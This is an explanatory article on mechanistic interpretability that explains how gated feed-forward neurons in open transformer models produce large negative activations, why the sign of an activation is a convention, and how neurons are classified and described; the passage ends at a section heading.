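# Large negative activations in the neuron-level analysis of transformer language models

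## Neurons, activation functions and the habit of reading only positive values

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Part of this computation runs through hidden units called neurons. In neuron-level analysis, researchers try to work out which inputs make a single neuron respond and how that response affects the prediction.

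A neuron responds to an input with a number called its activation. For years, researchers looked almost only at inputs that make this number large and positive. That was reasonable in the networks where the practice began, because their neurons' activations could not be negative. In many open models today, however, neurons can have large negative activations. These move the model's internal state just as far as positive activations of the same size, but in the opposite direction.

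### From the residual stream to a single neuron

At each token position, a transformer carries one long vector from the first layer to the last. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer takes it as input, computes an update and adds that update to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in this way. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because every update is an addition, researchers can examine what any part of the model added.

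The layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. Feed-forward layers also go by the name MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. They hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In its older, ungated form such a layer computes

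$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is a normalised copy of the residual stream, the $W$s and $b$s are numbers that the model learned in training, and $\phi$ is a simple function that acts on each entry of a vector separately. The same formula, written as a sum, shows the neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \phi(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i)\;w_{\text{out},i} + b_{\text{out}}$$

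Each term of the sum is one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its reading weights $w_{\text{in},i}$ with the input and adds the bias to get the pre-activation. The activation function $\phi$ turns the pre-activation into the activation, which multiplies the write vector $w_{\text{out},i}$, and the result is added to the residual stream. The write vector is fixed after training, so only the amount the neuron adds varies between texts. An activation of 3 adds three copies of the write vector, an activation of 0 adds nothing, and an activation of −3 would subtract three copies.

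Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the standard reason for studying individual neurons rather than individual entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be especially meaningful. Inside the feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. This makes it plausible, though not guaranteed, that a meaningful feature lines up with one neuron. In their models with a standard activation function, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of neurons. Many of the others seem to respond to several unrelated things.

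Researchers test whether a neuron matters by ablating it. They replace its activation with zero, an average or another fixed value and measure how much worse the model performs. They often measure performance with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

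### What the activation functions do below zero

Three activation functions matter here. The oldest, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive pre-activation $z$ unchanged and sets a negative one to 0.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a smoother alternative in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They started from a random version of ReLU, which multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by either one or zero, with the chance of a one growing as $z$ grows. For that chance they took $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Averaging over the randomness gives

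$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

The SiLU, or sigmoid linear unit, has the same build with the logistic sigmoid in place of $\Phi$:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Many papers call the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU) Swish. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) tests it on agents that play Tetris and describes its shape as an "undershooting" ReLU.

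The undershoot is the part of interest. For a negative $z$ both functions multiply a negative number by a small positive one, so the result is below zero. As $z$ falls further, the positive factor shrinks much faster than $z$ grows in size, and the product climbs back towards zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) contains a proof for SiLU: the function is negative for every negative input, tends to 0 as the input falls without limit, and therefore has a lowest point somewhere in between. Elfwing and colleagues put that point at about −0.28, for a pre-activation near −1.28. For GELU, setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum of about −0.17 near −0.75. Some values, computed from the definitions:

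| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.278 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −5 | 0 | about 0 | −0.033 |
| −10 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

An ungated GELU neuron's activation can never fall below −0.17, whatever the input or weights. A very negative pre-activation, such as −20, produces an activation of almost zero. A neuron that adds eight times its write vector on one text can therefore subtract at most about a sixth of that vector on another.

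GELU has a negative slope to the left of its minimum, which *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) discusses for its effect on training. In that region, a lower pre-activation gives a higher activation, so a pre-activation of −0.75 produces a more negative activation than one of −5. Sorting texts by pre-activation will therefore give a different bottom end of the list than sorting them by activation, although the tops of the two lists agree.

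### How researchers came to read only the positive side

The original transformer used ReLU, and so did the model Geva and colleagues studied for the best-known account of what feed-forward neurons do. In that account, a layer works like a store of keys and values. Each neuron's reading weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its write vector is a value that favours tokens likely to follow that pattern. The neuron's activation, or "memory coefficient", sets how strongly the value counts, and Geva and colleagues describe it as non-negative.

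Later work followed the method of their experiment. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and randomly selected ten neurons per layer, for a total of 160. For each neuron, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. For example, one neuron's top texts all ended in the word "substitutes", and another's were about television shows. Lower layers mostly showed surface patterns, such as a shared last word, and shared topics became more common from layer 10 upwards.

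The evidence on the value side is weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each write vector favours most with the token that followed the text on which the neuron's activation was highest. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. Above that, the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the tokens still differed for the great majority of neurons.

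Reading only the positive activations of a ReLU neuron misses none of its output. When the pre-activation is negative, whether −1 or −50, the activation is exactly zero and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. A list of texts sorted from the highest activation down therefore starts with the largest contributions and ends with texts tied at zero. Geva and colleagues could define "active" neurons as those with a non-zero coefficient in one place and a positive coefficient in another, because the two conditions are the same with ReLU. By this count, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. The method does leave out weaker positive activations, since 25 texts cover only the extreme top, but this limitation is unrelated to sign.

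In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of open models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters that also use ReLU. For most of their analyses, they ignored the size of the activation and recorded only whether each neuron was on or off at each token. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never turned on in over 20 million tokens of varied text. Other neurons turned on almost only for a single word and its variants, and the largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors. The activity of some other neurons depended on the position in the text and hardly at all on its content.

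Voita and colleagues found that a neuron can subtract from the residual stream without having a negative activation. For more than 80% of the token detectors, the write vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to "school", for example, promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" but suppresses "school" itself. Its activation is positive, and the suppression comes from the direction of the write vector. They saw this because they looked at the tokens a write vector suppresses as well as those it promotes, which earlier work had not done. They did not examine the input side in the same way, and a ReLU model has no negative activations to find there.

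Researchers continued this practice after models moved away from ReLU. Neuroscope, a widely used website from 2022, shows the texts with the highest activations for each neuron in a range of models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied models with GELU and still measured how often a neuron is active by the fraction of its activations above zero. Ignoring negative values is nearly harmless for an ungated GELU neuron, whose negative activations never exceed 0.17 in size. I would not call it fully harmless, though, because a layer has thousands of neurons and many small negative values can add up.

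### Gated neurons

The change that matters came with a different layer design. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced the Gated Linear Unit for convolutional language models: compute two linear projections of the input, pass one of them through a sigmoid, and multiply the two entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put this construction into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. With SiLU the layer is called SwiGLU, and with GELU it is called GEGLU:

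$$\mathrm{FF}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FF}_{\text{GEGLU}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. There are now three matrices where the ungated layer had two, and model code usually labels them gate, up and down projections. A single SwiGLU neuron adds

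$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\;w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream. It has two sets of reading weights and still only one write vector.

Shazeer compared the designs on a model that fills in missing stretches of text, and cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated versions so that all models had the same number of parameters. After full training, the log-perplexity was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. Perplexity was therefore about 5.12 with GEGLU, compared with 5.35 with ReLU. A layer that multiplied the two projections with no activation function reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer offered no explanation for the result and credited it to "divine benevolence".

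Gated layers are now common in open language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. All twelve have gated layers, with GEGLU in Gemma and SwiGLU in the rest.

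A gated neuron's activation has no lower bound, because no function limits the up projection before the multiplication. Suppose the gate projection gives 4 and the up projection gives −5. SiLU turns the 4 into about 3.93, the product is about −19.6, and the neuron subtracts nearly 20 times its write vector. An ungated GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −5 subtracts practically nothing. The small dip in SiLU or GELU plays no part in this example, and even a gated layer with ReLU, which has no dip, can produce large negative activations.

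Reading only positive values assumes that negative activations are small enough to ignore, which need not be true of gated neurons. A ranking of a gated neuron's activations from highest to lowest passes through zero and continues to negative values, whose contributions may be as large as those at the top. Counting a neuron as "active" only when its activation is positive leaves out these negative values, and setting a negative activation to zero in an ablation adds back whatever the neuron had subtracted.

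### Which number is negative

Much confusion in this area comes from using one word for several quantities. A gated neuron has three that can be negative:

| Quantity | Formula | Names in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Gate value | $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ | $x_{\text{gate}}$, pre-activation |
| Up value | $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ | $x_{\text{in}}$, linear input |
| Activation | $\mathrm{SiLU}(\text{gate value})\times\text{up value}$ | final activation, post-activation |

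SiLU turns a negative gate value into a number between −0.28 and 0, so the activation can be at most 0.28 times the size of the up value, and far less once the gate value drops well below −1.28. Large negative activations therefore come mainly from a positive gate value combined with a strongly negative up value. The same reasoning applies to GEGLU, which uses GELU in place of SiLU.

Researchers refer to different entries in this table when they discuss negative values. Gurnee and colleagues write that the neurons they found in several separately trained copies of GPT-2 "usually have negative activation" with occasional very positive values. This remark is based on pre-activation statistics. In those ungated models, the neurons output values close to zero most of the time, and the remark is not evidence of large subtractions. Work on Wasserstein neurons, whose pre-activations follow a distribution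 far from a Gaussian, also concerns negative inputs to the activation function. In the OPT study by Voita and colleagues, the only negative quantity of interest is the write vector's effect on particular tokens.

Gerstner and Schütze use "negative activation" for the final product, the number that multiplies the write vector. In *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for examining gated neurons, they point out that older tools assume ungated activation functions. *GLUScope* sorts a neuron's texts by the signs of the gate value and the up value, which gives four combinations. The activation alone is not enough to distinguish all four, since a positive product can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones.

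## How the signs inside a gated neuron decide what it writes

The gate value and the up value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. The table shows one example of each, using SiLU(3) ≈ 2.858 and SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.269.

| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds 5.7 write vectors |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts 5.7 write vectors |
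| −1 | −5 | 1.3 | adds 1.3 write vectors |
| −1 | 5 | −1.3 | subtracts 1.3 write vectors |

The activation has the same sign as the up value when the gate value is positive (an "open" gate) and the opposite sign when the gate value is negative. Large activations are much harder to produce with a negative gate value. With a gate value of −1, the up value would have to be about −21 to produce an activation of 5.7, and with a gate value of −5, about −171.

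A gate value of −1 and an up value of −5 give an activation of about 1.3, and so do a gate value of 3 and an up value of 0.47. The rest of the model therefore receives the same vector from the neuron in both cases.

How often each case should occur depends, to a first approximation, on the angle $\theta$ between the gate weights and the up weights. If the input were equally likely to point in any direction, the gate value and the up value would have the same sign with probability

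$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

If the two sets of weights were at a right angle, each of the four cases would occur a quarter of the time. If they were identical, the gate value and the up value would both equal $z$, and the activation would be $z^2/(1+e^{-z})$, which is never negative. Gerstner and Schütze measured this angle in their twelve gated models and found cosines mostly close to zero, so most gated neurons are close to the right-angle case. By this estimate, the gate should be open and the up value negative on roughly a quarter of all tokens.

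The estimate can be far off for a particular neuron because real inputs are not spread evenly over all directions. Gerstner and Schütze counted the four cases for every neuron of the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. One neuron in the last layer had a positive gate value and a negative up value on 67.7% of the tokens, whereas the estimate from its weights alone would be about 12%.

### From an activation to a token's score

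Leaving aside a normalisation just before the model computes its scores, a neuron with activation $a$ changes the score of token $t$ by

$$\Delta\,\text{score}(t) = a\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. The dot product in brackets is the alignment between the write vector and the token. Like the activation, it can be positive or negative.

Suppose a token has an alignment of −0.5 with the neuron in the table. An activation of −5.7 then raises the token's score by about 2.85, because the neuron subtracts a vector that points away from the token. An activation of +5.7 lowers the score by the same amount. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the increase makes the token about 17 times as likely relative to any token whose score stays the same.

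The neuron shifts the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary at once, each according to the token's alignment with the write vector. Lists of the tokens that a write vector promotes and suppresses describe the neuron's effect when its activation is positive. When the activation is negative, the neuron suppresses the tokens on the first list and promotes those on the second.

This "direct effect" leaves out two things. One is the normalisation, which accounts for the effect of a few neurons called "entropy neurons". The write vector of an entropy neuron lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so the formula gives nearly zero for every token. But the neuron still changes the length of the residual stream. The final normalisation divides by that length, so the scores of all tokens move further apart or closer together. Gerstner and Schütze found two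 entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer.

The formula also omits the neuron's effect on later layers, which read what it writes. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated GELU models and sorted the neurons by their effect when they fired. Most acted through neurons in later layers. Only a few moved the next-token scores directly, and most of those were in the last layers. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide near the end of a model but a poor one near the beginning.

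### Why the sign of an activation is a convention

Take any gated neuron, reverse its up weights and its write vector, and leave its gate weights alone. For every input $x$ the neuron now adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

The two minus signs cancel, so the model computes the same function. But the activation is the product of only the first two factors, so it changes sign on every input. This proof uses no property of SiLU, so it also applies to GEGLU and every other gated layer of this form. If the up projection has a bias, the bias must change sign too.

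Each neuron can be reversed independently of the others. OLMo-7B has 352,256 neurons, so $2^{352{,}256}$ sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, each with its own pattern of positive and negative activations.

Training does not favour a neuron over its reversed twin either. Developers usually draw the starting weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so the two are equally likely starting points. The gradients for the twin's up weights and write vector are also reversed, and common optimisers such as Adam respond to a reversed gradient with a reversed step. If two training runs started from the twins and saw the same data in the same order, the neurons would remain twins throughout. The random starting weights therefore determine which of the two ends up in a released model.

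The architecture of a gated layer gives no special status to a neuron's positive activations. A reader learns little from "This neuron activates positively on text about rugby" without also knowing the direction of the write vector. Reversing the signs of both the up weights and the write vector leaves the gate value, the size of the activation, the vector that the neuron adds, and the cosine between the up weights and the write vector unchanged. It flips the sign of the up value, the activation, the write vector's alignment with every token, and the cosines of the gate weights with the other two sets of weights. The share of a layer's activations that are positive, and any ranking of neurons by signed activation, therefore depend on which of the two equivalent versions of each neuron the model happens to contain.

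A neuron can have much larger activations on one side of zero than on the other. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons of OLMo-7B in detail and recorded their most extreme activations on 20 million tokens. One neuron ranged from −3.66 to 18.63, another from −2.18 to 12.79, and a third from −6.14 to 2.67. They note that for many of these neurons one extreme is much larger than the other, and that the larger one is often easier to interpret. The six are not a representative sample, because they were chosen from the last layers for having write vectors that single out a few tokens, but they do show that not every neuron is balanced. Reversing the first neuron would change its range to −18.63 to 3.66, which is equally lopsided.

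The symmetry does not extend to the gate. SiLU satisfies

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = z$$

and GELU satisfies the same identity. If SiLU simply changed sign with its input, the left side would be twice SiLU(z), and one could reverse the gate weights along with the write vector. In fact, reversing a gate value of 3 replaces a factor of 2.858 with a factor of −0.142, and the neuron goes from open to nearly shut. Only in a layer with no activation function, like the plain product that Shazeer also tested, can one reverse any two of a neuron's three weight vectors. A positive gate value is thus a real feature of how a neuron responds to a text, whereas a positive up value means something only in relation to the write vector.

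The same identity explains why the positive side does have a special status in ungated neurons, where the reading weights feed straight into the activation function and reversing their signs produces a different neuron.

### Two ways to lower a token's score

Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between each GPT-2 neuron's write vector and every token's unembedding vector, looking for neurons with unusual patterns. For most neurons these cosines are spread fairly evenly, but for a few, a small group of tokens lies far out on one side. Such a neuron is a "prediction neuron" if the outlying cosines are positive, since it promotes those tokens, and a "suppression neuron" if they are negative.

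These names fit only when the activation is positive, which is a safe assumption in GPT-2 because GELU never goes below −0.17. A suppression neuron with an alignment of −0.5 and an activation of 5.7 lowers a token's score by 2.9, while a negative activation can raise it by at most 0.085. Most of the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT work the same way.

A gated neuron can also lower the token's score with a write vector that favours the token, if its activation is negative. With an alignment of +0.5 and an activation of −5.7, the score again falls by 2.9. On any single text, this is the same mechanism as in the suppression neuron, described with opposite signs. Reversing the signs of both the up weights and the write vector gives the suppression neuron's alignment of −0.5 and activation of 5.7.

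On any given text, an ungated suppression neuron either lowers its tokens' scores or leaves them nearly unchanged. A gated neuron whose up value takes both signs while the gate is open can lower a token's score on one text and raise it by just as much on another. Neither "prediction" nor "suppression" fully describes such a neuron, whichever direction its weights point.

Gerstner and Schütze ran into this problem when they applied Gurnee and colleagues' categories to OLMo-7B. They could no longer tell from the write vector which way a neuron usually pushes, so they guessed the usual sign of the activation from the cosine between the gate weights and the up weights. If the two point in similar directions, an open gate should tend to come with a positive up value. They then combined this guess with the side on which the outlying tokens lay. The resulting label does not depend on the sign convention,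 because reversing a neuron changes both signs, but it relies on a guess they call "not very trustworthy". They counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, together about half a percent of the model's neurons. Most were in the final layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found them in GPT-2.

### Fixing the convention

Researchers can remove the ambiguity with a fixed rule for choosing between the two equivalent versions of a neuron. One natural rule is to flip the signs of the up weights and the write vector whenever the cosine between the gate weights and the up weights is negative, so that this cosine is always positive.

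Gerstner and Schütze seem to have adopted such a rule between their two papers. In the 2025 paper, neuron 31.9634 (number 9,634 in the last layer) had extreme activations of 5.12 and −3.48, and the cosine between its gate and up weights was −0.72. In *GLUScope*, which uses preprocessed weights, the extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, and the gate and up weights point in similar directions. Reversing the signs of the up weights and the write vector accounts for all of these changes. One neuron cannot establish the general rule, but the comparison shows that published signs for the same neuron in the same model can differ and both be correct.

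Oh and colleagues similarly describe later work by Gerstner's group as a classification with "the gate's sign gauged away". In physics, a gauge is a choice in how something is described that doesn't affect the thing itself. The choice removed here is how the gate weights point relative to the other two vectors, while the sign of the gate value on a given text remains.

With this convention, we would expect from the weights alone that every neuron has more positive activations than negative ones. If a neuron is still often strongly negative, we can infer that its inputs are distributed quite unevenly. Without a stated convention, a neuron may be strongly negative only because the random starting weights led to that version of it rather than the equivalent one with opposite signs.

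### Six classes of neuron

The cosine between a neuron's up weights and write vector does not change under the reversal, so it can be used to measure whether the neuron writes the direction that its up weights read. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by this cosine and the one between gate weights and write vector. For the second, they use only the absolute value because the sign alone carries no information. They count two vectors as similar if their cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.5.

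| Class | Gate weights and write vector (absolute cosine) | Up weights and write vector (cosine) | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | below 0.5 | at least 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | at least 0.5 | −0.5 or lower | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | below 0.5 | −0.5 or lower | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | at least 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
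| Orthogonal output | below 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

The counts include neurons that Gerstner and Schütze mark as atypical members of their class. An enrichment neuron writes more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron writes the opposite direction. In the conditional forms, the gate weights detect a different direction, which acts as a condition. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction of its gate weights, and the up value sets the amount. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

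Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, but it is demanding. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so the threshold is more than 30 standard deviations from zero. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as orthogonal output even though two random vectors would almost never have a cosine that large. Their plots of individual neurons show no cluster around zero, where unrelated weights would lie, and many of the orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below it. Cosines close to 1 or −1 are also very rare, so even an enrichment neuron usually adds something related to what it detected rather than an exact copy.

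Most neurons have gate and up weights nearly at right angles, but the two can still respond to the same concept. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons that use this arrangement for what they call double checking: the gate and up weights test for the same concept in different ways, and a strong positive activation requires both tests to succeed. If both sets of weights were (1, 0), half of all directions would open the gate with a positive up value. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), only a quarter do, and another quarter open the gate with a negative up value. The arrangement therefore makes the neuron more selective about strong positive activations and also allows large negative ones.

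#### What the signs do in each class

The class names suggest that a neuron always strengthens or always weakens a direction. Whether it does depends on the signs, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that one measures the up value $u$ and the gate value $g$ a second time, just after the neuron has written to the residual stream, and ignores any change in the normalisation. The neuron added $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{out}}$, so the new values are

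$$u' = u\,\big(1 + \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\;w_{\text{up}}\cdot w_{\text{out}}\big)$$

$$g' = g\,\big(1 + \sigma(g)\,u\;w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is always positive.

In the first equation, the factor in brackets does not depend on the sign of $u$. For a conditional depletion neuron with $w_{\text{up}}\cdot w_{\text{out}} = -0.1$ and a gate value of 3, the factor is about 0.71, so an up value of 2 shrinks to 1.43 and an up value of −2 shrinks to −1.43. The neuron pulls the up value towards zero in both cases, although its activation is positive in the first and negative in the second. Similarly, a conditional enrichment neuron with an open gate pushes the up value further from zero, whatever its sign. A negative activation of an enrichment neuron is therefore still enrichment, but it strengthens the opposite of the direction that the up weights read.

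Gerstner and Schütze describe a conditional enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B that detects "well" with both sets of reading weights and promotes "well". It was most active on an "Oh" followed by ", well". If its gate were open while its up weights detected the opposite of "well", its activation would be negative and it would push "well" down further. They also describe a conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 that promotes "these" when the residual stream lacks "these" but contains something like "nowadays", which makes sense given the phrase "these days". If its gate were open and "these" were strongly present, its up value would be negative and it would remove some of "these" from the residual stream.

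A slightly negative gate value reverses the effect described by the first equation, because SiLU(g) is then negative. With a gate value of −1, the factor for the depletion neuron above becomes about 1.03, and an up value of 2 grows to 2.05. The depletion neuron now weakly enriches, and an enrichment neuron would weakly deplete. The reversal is always small, since SiLU never falls below −0.28. Still, Gerstner and Schütze report a depletion neuron that reinforces the word "again" in this way, and they believe this is the first demonstrated case of negative SiLU values playing an important part in a transformer.

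In the second equation, which applies to proportional change neurons, the roles are exchanged, so the factor in brackets depends on the sign of the up value and not on the sign of the gate value. With $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_{\text{out}} = 0.1$ and a gate value of 3, an up value of 2 raises the gate value to 3.57, and an up value of −2 lowers it to 2.43. The same neuron with the same open gate can therefore strengthen a direction on one text and weaken it on another. Examining both signs matters most for this class of neurons.

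A proportional change neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B illustrates this. Its gate opens when the word "when" is absent from the residual stream, and its write vector points away from "when". If the stream contains words about timing or dates, the up value is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If such words are absent too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Its activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67, so its largest activations by magnitude are negative in the weights as released. A list of its most positive activations would contain only texts on which it suppresses "when".

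Both equations apply to plain enrichment and depletion neurons. In these neurons, the gate weights point in roughly the same direction as the up weights or roughly the opposite direction, so an open gate largely determines the sign of the up value. If the gate and up weights point in opposite directions, most large activations should be negative, and reversing the neuron would make them positive.

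An orthogonal output neuron writes a new direction, and changing the sign of either the up value or the gate value makes it write the opposite direction. One such neuron, in layer 29, promotes "there" and had its highest activation after "here or". If its gate were open and its up value negative, it would suppress "there".

#### The pattern across layers

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to all twelve models and found much the same pattern in each. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, rising to as much as half between layers 7 and 11. More than 80% of those neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Towards the end of the model, the median cosine between up weights and write vector falls below zero, so most neurons write against what their up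 weights read, and a new cluster of neurons appears close to the pure depletion case.

The models differ in some details. In Yi, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear before returning at about 25% per layer in layers 11 to 17 of 32. The OLMo models have a noticeable group of conditional depletion neurons soon after the enrichment wave. In OLMo-1B, this group reaches 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

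Gerstner and Schütze propose that the early-middle layers enrich concepts with related information, for instance by adding "Dublin" where the stream contains "Ireland", while the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. This fits other researchers' findings on the stages of processing in transformers. But the evidence for it comes from weights and a handful of case studies, and their 2025 paper left testing it by ablation to future work.

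Gerstner's group has since reworked the classification in *Weakening Neurons*. According to Oh and colleagues, it now sorts neurons into "strengthening" and "weakening", which correspond to enrichment and depletion. It also compares each neuron's cosine with a baseline from the same model, computed from mismatched pairs that combine one neuron's reading weights with another's write vector. The paper's subtitle attributes "outsize influence" to the weakening neurons. Cosines cannot support that claim, because they measure only the angles between weight vectors, not how much worse the model would perform without the neuron.

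In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze report a "strong negative correlation" between a neuron's up-write cosine and how often its gate value is positive, and their published code computes it one layer at a time. Neurons that weaken what they read thus tend to have open gates on more tokens than neurons that strengthen it. Reversing a neuron changes neither the cosine nor the gate value, so sign conventions cannot explain the correlation. A large activation of either sign requires an open gate, which depletion neurons have more often.

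Ungated models show something similar. Oh and colleagues point out that most of the very frequently active neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia models studied by Gurnee and colleagues have write vectors nearly opposite to their reading weights, which nobody had explained. In Oh and colleagues' own GELU models with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons write against the direction they respond to, compared with half before training. This pattern appears within the first few percent of training and does not form when the tokens are shuffled, so it seems to depend on the structure of language. When they reversed these neurons' write vectors but not their reading weights, the model's output moved towards common tokens. Unlike the double reversal of a gated neuron, reversing only the write vectors changes what the model computes.

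However, the layer patterns of ungated and gated models differ. Neurons that oppose their own input appear mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, according to Gerstner and Schütze, and mostly in later layers of gated models. Findings about OLMo-1B, a gated model, also appear to conflict. Oh and colleagues found that its most strongly coupled neurons oppose their input in every layer except the last, where they amplify it, whereas Gerstner and Schütze found that all their models tend towards depletion at the end.

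The two results may well be compatible, because the measurements differ. Gerstner and Schütze compare the write vector with the up weights as they stand, for all neurons. Oh and colleagues take the sixteen strongest neurons in a layer and compare the write vector with the direction in which the input would have to move to raise the activation, averaged over many texts. For a gated neuron that direction is

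$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,w_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,u\,w_{\text{gate}}$$

with $\mathrm{SiLU}'$ for the slope of SiLU. The up weights enter with a factor of SiLU(g), which is negative whenever the gate value is. If a neuron's gate is slightly negative on most texts, the average can point against the up weights, and a depletion neuron by the first measure will come out as an amplifying neuron by the second. Oh and colleagues warn that the two readings can diverge in gated models for this reason. Whether it explains the last layer of OLMo-1B would require a count of how often the gates of those particular neurons are open.

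## Describing a neuron from text examples of each sign

A neuron's weights narrow down what it could respond to, but researchers usually use text to find out what it does respond to. The standard method, which Geva and colleagues used, is still to collect the texts on which the neuron's activation peaked highest and look for what they have in common. If the top texts all concern reinforcement learning and the peaks fall on words like "policy" and "learning", researchers conclude that the neuron detects reinforcement learning terms.

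Reading these texts by hand is slow. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 also scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. A description scored well if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, note that this system put activations on a scale from 0 to 10. The lack of negative numbers matters little for GPT-2, because its neurons are ungated, but on a gated neuron the same scale would hide the negative half of the activation range.

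### Keeping both ends of the list

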